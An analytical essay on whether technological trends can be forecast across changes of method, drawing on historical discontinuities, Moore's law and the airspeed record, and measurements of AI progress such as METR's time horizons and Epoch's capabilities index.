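The Soviet R-7 made the first successful test flight of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. According to AI Impacts, early intercontinental missiles travelled at about 11,000 miles per hour and cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could "plausibly have predicted" the jump. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 already had a range of about 200 miles. In the simple formula for a rocket's range, range rises with the square of speed, so a rocket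 needed only 2.8 times the V-2's speed to go eight times as far.

Such a forecast would still have depended on rocket development continuing. If it had stalled, aeroplanes could have caught up, and the jump would have been smaller or would not have happened. AI Impacts also knew which rival had succeeded when it described what an attentive observer could have done.

### Two jumps that depended on physics

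Nuclear weapons had no weaker version that forecasters could have plotted beforehand. AI Impacts compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. At the earlier rate, explosives would have needed more than 5,000 years to improve that much.

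Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while a fission weapon releases the much larger energy stored in atomic nuclei. A fission weapon also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers could not start with a tiny one and make it gradually bigger. The history of TNT and earlier explosives contained no information about either fact.

Some physicists did have warning of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but did not know of an element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later. In 1933, a forecaster could have described what an atomic bomb would require, but had no good way to judge whether one was physically possible. By 1939, the question was much narrower, though few people could answer it.

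The speed of what followed also depended on money and the war. AI Impacts estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and notes that by the time people understood the weapon was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale. If physicists had discovered fission decades earlier, when it would have been harder to exploit, forecasters might have had much more time to prepare.

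Forecasters who relied on established theory were wrong about superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911, mercury became the first known superconductor, losing its resistance at 4.2 kelvin, a little above absolute zero. Researchers then found materials that worked at gradually higher temperatures. In 1957, physicists developed BCS theory to explain the phenomenon, and others took it to mean that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 kelvin.

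In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that became a superconductor at around 30 kelvin. AI Impacts observes that this temperature was not far above the trend, but the material was surprising because earlier record-holders were metals and alloys. The following year, a related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. A forecaster who looked only at the temperatures would have had little reason for excitement in 1986, but specialists who recognised the ceramic as an anomaly (Kuhn's term for a result that does not fit the paradigm) had roughly a year's notice of the 1987 jump.

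*The structure of invention* can help explain how these four cases differ. Some inventors start with a purpose and look for a principle that will serve it, while others start with a newly discovered phenomenon and look for a use. The builders of transatlantic aircraft and missiles had a purpose and known principles, so forecasters could measure how far the machines still had to improve. Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors depended on phenomena that nobody had observed a few years before. Until someone observed them, forecasters had no performance figures to extrapolate.

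Forecasters also can't predict a jump after every major discovery. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts survey update, roughly estimates that the twentieth century produced 70 advances in basic science of similar importance, but she thinks far fewer immediately led to a new capability. Penicillin was one of the 70, but AI Impacts found no jump that it caused.

### When theory points to the limits of a method

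Scientists can sometimes show that a technology will fail before it does. The historian Edward Constant called this a presumptive anomaly in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). The technology still works and may still be improving, but theory implies that it will work badly under future conditions, or that a radically different system would do much better. In Kuhn's account of science, by contrast, researchers lose confidence in a paradigm because of troublesome results they already have.

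Constant's main example was the change from piston engines and propellers to jet engines. In the late 1920s, propeller aircraft were still getting faster. But aerodynamic theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, and that propellers would become very inefficient before it got there. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, because they go round as well as forward. If the propeller has diameter *D* and turns *n* times a second, and the aircraft flies at speed *v*, the speed of the tips through the air is

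√(*v*² + (π*nD*)²).

Suppose a propeller 3 metres across turns 25 times a second. Its rotation alone moves the tips at 236 metres per second. At high altitude, where sound travels at about 300 metres per second, the tips reach the speed of sound when the aircraft flies at 186 metres per second, or about 415 miles per hour. Shock waves then form on the blades, drag rises sharply, and each increase in engine power adds less thrust.

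This calculation lets a forecaster estimate a ceiling before the trend shows any sign of bending, which the curve fitting in the previous section could not do. Engineers can raise the ceiling by using slower propellers or thinner blades, but they can see why the limit exists and work out how much each change would help.

Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently developed turbojets, which need no propeller. Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, and an aircraft with von Ohain's engine made the first turbojet flight in August 1939. No one could have predicted from the problem with propellers alone that the turbojet would replace them, or that this would take about a decade. Engineers first needed better compressors and turbines, and materials that could withstand the heat. The British Air Ministry initially declined to support Whittle's work.

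Superconductors show how such reasoning can go wrong. Theory appeared to set a limit there too, before experiments reached it. BCS theory explains conventional superconductors well, but the limit people drew from it did not apply to the new ceramics. A theoretical limit is most useful to a forecaster who knows exactly which designs or materials it covers. The propeller calculation covers only propellers, so it gave no reason to expect aircraft in general to stop getting faster.

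### Steps in the record

Even when forecasters know that a better method exists, progress may come in bursts that are hard to time. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with sharp improvements after long periods of little or none, instead of following a single S-curve. They also found that the paths of rival technologies may cross more than once or never. The pattern in Christensen's disk drives, which started behind and then caught up, is therefore one of several possible patterns.

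If technologies often improve in steps, a flat stretch is weak evidence of a ceiling. A forecaster who fits an S-curve during such a stretch could predict the end of progress shortly before the next step.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for steps in a much larger collection of about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They defined a capability as one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the value that only the best 1% of products matched or exceeded and recorded how far it rose above its previous best. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into episodes.

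In 29 hand-selected capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted only one year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% as the threshold rose from about 12% to a doubling. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement on a log scale.

These figures show that the best products improved unevenly, but not that a special process of sudden change was at work. In the researchers' wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. If each year independently had an 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last one year. The 29 capabilities may have had a higher rate, but most episodes should be short when large advances are rare. The 79.3% figure also partly reflects how the researchers chose the periods, since each had to start with a large gain,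 but the two following years didn't need one.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether two models could predict the advances. The simpler model used four facts about a capability's own history, including its recent progress and the time since its last advance. The second added 20 indicators from the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers, growth in the number of products and progress in related capabilities. They trained both models only on earlier years, used them to estimate the chance of a substantial advance in the next year, and scored them on the 19 years from 2005 to 2023.

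One score was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen case with an advance than to one without. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5. The extra indicators lowered the AUC by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.074, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. The worst year was 2009, when there were only four advances to predict and the indicators lowered the AUC from 0.54 to 0.28. The average change was still a decrease without that year, and a different type of model gave similar results.

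The larger model was also overconfident. Its forecasts between 20% and 30% averaged 24%, but advances followed in only 10.7% of those cases. Its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the simpler model's 0.098 (lower is better). Always forecasting 11%, the overall frequency in the test years, would have scored about 0.0975. Nobody knew that frequency in advance, but the comparison suggests that even the simpler model's probabilities added little information beyond the base rate.

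Advances did not become noticeably more likely as more time passed since the last one. In the researchers' data, the chance of an advance fell slightly with time, but the decline was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. These records therefore don't support the claim that a capability can be "due" for a breakthrough.

Other information might produce better forecasts. The earliest models learned from as few as 55 past observations, which is very few for 24 predictors. With so little data, extra predictors can easily make forecasts worse. The catalogues also lacked data on prices, sales and what customers needed. M'Hamdi and Jeong limit their negative result to the indicators and models they tested, and propose collecting evidence of demand from dated documents.

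They were also predicting advances in components, which are not necessarily paradigm shifts. A 30% increase in the clock speed of a manufacturer's memory chips in a year can count as a substantial advance even if its engineers have only refined the old design. A new method might not be counted if its first products are worse than the best existing ones, as 5.25-inch disk drives were in 1981.

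## Does a long trend continue when the method behind it changes?

A forecaster may be able to extend a trend without knowing what the next method will be. If engineers find a new method whenever an old one reaches its limit, performance will keep rising.

The best-known argument that a trend can continue when its method changes is about computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. These machines used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and that engineers move to a new paradigm as the old one nears its limits, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

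He attributed this to feedback. In his model, the speed a dollar buys is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and their knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Both then grow exponentially, and they grow faster still if spending on computers also rises exponentially. But the equations do not include paradigms. In them, a given increase in knowledge always adds the same amount of speed, which stops being true when a method reaches its limits. The evidence that a new method will arrive in time to replace it therefore has to come from the historical record.

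That record is fairly good for computing. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) calls Kurzweil's exact numbers debatable but agrees that performance grew exponentially throughout the century.

However, the growth rate increased over time. By Kurzweil's account, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the three-year doubling time to 2000 would have predicted a 100,000-fold improvement. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his data rises about 2.2 billion-fold over those 50 years. The forecaster would have been right that computing would keep improving after the vacuum tube, but would have underestimated the improvement by a factor of about 20,000.

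In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied a similar argument to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks) must be far away because large language models can never become AGI. Alexander replied that AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep giving better results. If larger models stopped giving better results, he expected "a few months of confusion" while the companies tried proposals they already had. He thought progress would then resume from where it had stopped, at the same rate. If he is right, forecasters can extrapolate from the progress of language models even if those models never become AGI.

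Alexander's argument also explains why the lack of an obvious successor to a method is weak evidence that none exists. Companies rarely spend heavily on an alternative while their current method still works.

### Stacked S-curves

Suppose one method levels off at 10 units of performance, the next at 100 and a third at 1,000, and each takes over as the previous one levels off. On a log chart, performance climbs in equal steps, which look like a straight line over a long enough period. But to keep the line straight, each method has to be ten times as good as the last. If every new method added only another 10 units, performance would go from 10 to 20 to 30, and the line would gradually flatten.

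In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) found such steps within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. They fitted six S-curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel released each year between 1959 and 2013. In each curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. They tentatively linked the curves to changes in manufacturing, such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s and the use of shorter-wavelength light to print circuits in the 1990s.

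The pauses result partly from the method, because the algorithm that searched for waves favoured flat stretches of at least four years. A model with only two waves also fitted the data better than a version of Moore's law with two constant growth rates. The number of S-curves in a record depends partly on how finely the analyst divides it.

In Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress, technologies multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. Their theorem concerns *k* components whose product is

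*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α).

Here *x* is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and the components reach their inflection points at intervals of α, which must be at least 2. Before the first inflection point, the product grows roughly as e^(*kx*), so its growth rate is *k* times that of a single component. Growth slows each time a component levels off.

For example, if four components each start out doubling every four years, their product doubles every year. The product takes 16 months to double once the first component has levelled off, two years once the second has, and four years once the third has. Ge and colleagues proved that by the last inflection point the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can double at most twice more.

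A forecaster with noisy data could easily miss the change in doubling time from 12 months to 16. The product would keep doubling every year only if a fifth component started contributing as the first flattened, then a sixth as the second flattened, and so on. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's exponential trend as a forecast that breakthroughs will keep coming. They note that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but that more are not guaranteed. They also say that researchers still need to test whether AI technologies multiply in this way.

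A model with a fixed number of S-curves always ends in a plateau, whatever data it is fitted to. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrived. They found similar dates in counts of AI papers. But neither count measures what AI can do, and the forecast of a decline depends on leaving out any future wave. Kurzweil's forecast depends on new paradigms continuing to arrive at least through this century.

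### Moore's law after clock speeds stalled

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore extended a line through five data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would grow from about 64 to 65,000 in ten years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components in 1975, so his prediction was too high by only a factor of two.

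Moore then forecast a slowdown by looking at what had caused the growth. About half of it had come from smaller components and larger chips, and the rest from wasting less space between components. The new memory chip had no wasted space left, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two. Intel abandoned that type of memory because it made too many errors, but the number of components on processors did then double about every two years.

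For decades, making transistors smaller also made them better. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage together, making it faster without producing more heat per square millimetre of chip. This pattern, which became known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were switched off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and faster chips became too hot.

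The National Research Council found that the speed at which processors run a single stream of instructions had improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, then much more slowly. Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* compares an Intel processor from 2004 with a later one that had about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million. The later chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, was only slightly faster. It reached 4.4 gigahertz, while forecasters had once expected around 30 gigahertz by 2010.

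But transistor counts kept rising. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and more than 5 billion for a chip launched in 2014. That is about 21 doublings in 43 years, or one every two years.

Chip makers used many of the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, four cores make the program about 3.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. A forecaster in 2004 who correctly predicted transistor counts could therefore still have been badly wrong about how quickly an existing program would run.

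Moore's law also lasted because the industry tried to make it last. Companies expected their competitors to keep up with it and feared falling behind. Their shared roadmap set out what the next generations of chips would require, so suppliers could work towards the same dates. Because the trend was partly planned, it is weaker evidence that technologies without such coordination will progress as steadily.

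A plan also needs customers who will pay for it. In 2015, the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the cost of making each square centimetre of chip had been rising by about 10% a year, while the area of each transistor shrank by about 25%. The cost per transistor was therefore falling by about 17% a year. If the area kept shrinking at that rate, the cost per transistor would stop falling once the cost per square centimetre rose by 33% a year.

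*The chips are down for Moore's law* (Waldrop, 2016) reported that the chip industry would soon stop pursuing the law. MIT Technology Review reported that the industry was scrapping its roadmap and that Intel had delayed its next generation of transistors by more than a year. This roughly fits Kurzweil's 2001 prediction that Moore's law would end by 2019. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack some circuits in layers, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

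Mack expected Moore's law to continue but to change its meaning again, as it had when the industry's focus moved from putting more components on each chip to making each transistor smaller and cheaper. In the next phase, chips would combine different functions, such as sensing and processing. People could go on calling this Moore's law, but it would not give forecasters a regular doubling time to extrapolate.

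### The airspeed record

Jets replaced propellers in the official airspeed record in 1945, when a British Gloster Meteor flew at 606 miles per hour. For the next decade, the record rose by about 22 miles per hour a year, not much faster than its long-run average. It began rising much faster in 1956 with the Fairey Delta 2, another jet. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until just before that flight, and by 129 a year from then until 1965. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia without verifying it.

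The table extends both trends from the last record before each forecast.

| Year | Actual record (mph) | Forecast made in 1955, at 16 mph a year | Forecast made in 1965, at 129 mph a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 822 | – | – |
| 1965 | 2,070 | 982 | – |
| 1976 | 2,193 | 1,158 | 3,489 |
| 2025 | 2,193 | 1,942 | 9,810 |

The record has not changed since an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set it in 1976. Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still lists the SR-71 as the fastest crewed aircraft with air-breathing jet engines. The 1955 forecast was too low for decades, but by 2025 it was much closer than the 1965 forecast, only because the record had stopped rising.

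In his earlier essay on S-curves, Alexander wrote that the last generation of engines had reached its limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop something better. Engineers did know how to fly faster, since the rocket-powered X-15 had carried a pilot at 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, but a bomber had to lift it into the air first, and its fuel lasted only minutes. Missiles could already deliver weapons faster than any aircraft, and satellites could photograph foreign territory without risking a pilot. Governments had less reason to pay for a faster jet, so the record stopped rising even though people were still finding faster ways to travel.

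AI Impacts (2019) found that the land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, but rose by 164 miles per hour a year soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle appeared. A change of method can therefore raise a trend's rate greatly or leave it almost unchanged, as the first jet aircraft did.

### Would a new AI method keep the old pace?

Alexander's prediction requires a successor to be nearly ready when language models stop improving. Training models to reason in steps is an encouraging recent example, since in Ge and colleagues' fit it arrived just as improvement in the underlying models was slowing. But companies could add this training to models they already had, and replacing language models altogether might be much harder.

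Chip manufacturing shows that even a well-funded and clearly identified successor to an existing method can arrive late. Chip makers planned to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but did not use it for large-scale production until about 2019. Meanwhile, they kept shrinking transistors by printing the finest patterns in several passes, which took longer and cost more. The trend continued despite the delay because they could still improve the old method. If language models stopped improving, AI companies might not be able to keep improving their existing method in the same way.

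A new method may also start far behind the old one. Alexander points out that ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but says companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have huge data centres, so they could give a promising new method far more computing power straight away. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay if the new method works well on the same chips.

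Someone would also have to pay for the transition. A company whose models had stopped improving would have a strong incentive to find a new method, and so would its competitors. But its investors might become less willing to fund large data centres just when it needed to test several uncertain alternatives. The airspeed record stopped rising when a faster jet was no longer worth the cost. Demand for more capable AI seems much less likely to disappear, though customers could decide that existing systems are good enough for most of their work.

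Even a successful new method might not continue the trend forecasters are watching. METR's time horizon is based mostly on software tasks. A method that made AI much better at controlling robots or learning from a few examples might lengthen that horizon only a little at first, just as many existing programs ran no faster when chips gained cores after 2004.

Alexander gives little reason to expect the new method to improve at the same rate. If AI progress depends mainly on how quickly companies add computing power and researchers, a new method might keep much of the old pace. If it depends more on how well a particular method turns those resources into results, the pace could change in either direction. Computing speed per dollar went from doubling every three years to doubling every year as the hardware changed. The number of components on a chip slowed from doubling every year to doubling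 every two years without a change of paradigm in Kurzweil's sense.

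## How steady has the progress of learning-based AI been?

Learning-based AI has already changed methods several times. Its history is therefore a test of the first premise of the argument about AI, that progress has been steady, and gives some idea of how those changes affected the pace.

### From perceptrons to expert systems

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to sort inputs into two groups. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and chose the group based on whether the total exceeded a threshold. After each error, a learning rule raised or lowered the weights. The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine would one day walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence.

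In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units cannot compute some simple functions. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer can compute the function, but researchers had no widely known way to train one.

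Most AI researchers and their funders were by then more interested in programs built on explicit rules. In the 1970s, a Stanford team wrote about 600 rules for MYCIN, an expert system that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. Outside specialists later rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease doctors. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON grew from under a thousand rules in 1980 to around ten thousand by the end of the decade, and the company needed a permanent team to maintain them. The market for specialised expert-system computers collapsed in 1987. At the start of the 1980s, a forecaster extending the trend in AI would have been extending the progress of hand-written rules.

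Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would affect that error. By 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained such a network to read handwritten postal codes.

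Neural networks lost favour again in the 1990s and 2000s, this time mostly to other learning-based methods, so learning from data as a whole did not slump. Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups of examples, often worked as well and were easier to train. Engineers also used statistical learning in speech recognition and spam filters.

### ImageNet and after

The slump ended with an image-recognition contest. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and the programs sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. The table gives the winning error rates. Those up to 2014 come from the organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues,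 2015).

| Year | Winner's error rate | Change from the previous year | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | Hand-designed image features, learned classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | −9% | Hand-designed image features, learned classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | −36% | Neural network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −29% | Refined version of the 2012 network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | −43% | Neural network with 22 layers |
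| 2015 | 3.6% | −46% | Neural network with 152 layers and shortcuts between them |

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with a neural network that learned its own image features. Using additional training photographs, they reduced the error rate to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival team. The network's basic design was more than twenty years old, but they had far more labelled data than earlier researchers and trained it on graphics chips, which perform many calculations in parallel.

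The drop in error in 2012 would have taken about five years at the previous year's rate of improvement. That is below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, and a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend. The faster improvement after 2012 is clearer than the jump itself. The error would have halved in about eight years at the 2010–2011 rate, but it halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2015.

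In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which makes much better use of chips that work in parallel. A transformer trained for three and a half days on eight chips scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best.

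OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, a stage known as pre-training. Its first such model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.

The next major change came from human feedback. OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and adjusted the first model to give answers the second rated highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A forecaster who judged progress by model size would have missed this improvement.

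Reasoning models followed in September 2024. OpenAI trained them by trial and error, rewarding them for correct results. It reported that its o1 model, with one attempt at each problem, solved 74% of a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

### One run or several

Described as learning from data, this record is one unbroken run since 2012. Described by method, it is several short ones.

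| Main new source of progress | From | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks trained on labelled examples | 2012 | 5 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 1 |
| Large-scale pre-training | 2018 | 4 |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 2 |
| Training to reason | 2024 | – |

None of the periods in the table lasted more than five years before a new method began driving progress. But developers mostly added the new methods to the old ones. Reasoning models, for example, are still transformers pre-trained on text. The changes between periods were therefore much smaller than the change from hand-written rules to neural networks.

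How steady the progress looks also depends on the start date. A history that starts in 2012 begins with a famous success and leaves out the two long slumps that neural networks went through after 1958. During either slump, an observer could easily have concluded that the approach had failed.

No single data series measures AI progress over the whole period since 2012. Researchers stopped holding the ImageNet classification contest after 2017, when the error rate had fallen to 2.3%, and METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2, from 2019. People who call progress since 2012 steady mean that researchers kept producing better systems, which is a weaker claim than a constant rate of growth. Forecasters can test the stronger claim only on the years since 2019, when the leading systems METR measured were all transformers pre-trained on text.

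### Doubling times since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and a possible speed-up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time from three starting dates, using both its original tasks and the newer set. The table also shows the annual growth that each newer figure implies and a forecast for April 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025.

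| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 9 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 11 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours |

All three lines are straight on a log scale and fit the same technology, but after a year the fastest forecast is almost five times the slowest. The periods they cover also overlap. The seven-month average includes the fast years after 2024, so growth before then must have been slower than that average.

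Some of the measured speed-up comes from METR's change to a newer set of tasks. METR did not retest models from before 2023 on this set, so its long-run figure combines old and new estimates. The newer tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, which made the trend steeper. But the original tasks also show faster growth since 2024.

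Growth was uneven even within these periods. On the newer tasks, METR measured time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023), about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Between the first two models, the horizon grew at a rate that would take more than two years to double it. It then doubled about every two and a half months until Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little less than every four months after that. The early estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so the first of these rates could easily be wrong. Even so, it is hard to describe growth from 2023 to 2025 as having a constant rate.

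Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that there are two trends, with reasoning models shortening the doubling time from about seven months to three and a half. The timing is roughly right, but a break chosen after looking at the chart always seems sharper than one predicted in advance.

Later data left the trend since 2023 almost unchanged. Poleg, whose chart of METR's estimates runs to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the April model, which is slightly above the fastest forecast in the table. METR's measurements stop being reliable at that length, so this estimate cannot show whether growth had sped up again. METR also does not test every leading model. By early September 2026, it still listed no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or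 Grok 4.3.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the human timings than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when failed human attempts were included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3 without changing the doubling time.

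METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished faster than typical professionals. This would make the longest tasks look too short, which would change the slope of the trend and understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this possible error.

### A break in Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A point on the index has no meaning outside it, but the index can cover far more kinds of test than METR's measure, which uses software tasks.

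In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. By this rule, the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to four, close to METR's own figures. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks, but it does suggest that the acceleration was not peculiar to METR's tasks.

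The April 2024 date is five months before o1-preview, which suggests that reasoning models don't explain the whole acceleration. However, a fitted break can easily be off by several months, particularly when few models came out around that time.

The acceleration may also be narrower than a general index suggests. When Epoch AI looked for it in separate measures, the three that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, so developers can easily use trial-and-error training. Epoch found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule one out.

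Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024.

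METR's investigation of Anthropic points to a second acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a pace 1.3 to 3 times that of its baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, plausible. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Epoch, however, found part of the baseline period unusually fast. Both could be right, since Epoch compared the whole industry with its earlier record, while METR compared one company with itself. Whether AI is now above its trend therefore depends on which years forecasters treat as normal.

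### What a longer time horizon means

A straight line shows steady progress only if equal distances on it represent equal improvements. METR's curve assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, the chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t* follows

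ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*),

where α is the system's ability, β is the same for all systems, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, provided that it never fell.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour are not much harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. A system therefore needs far less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both alternative models predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of them fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

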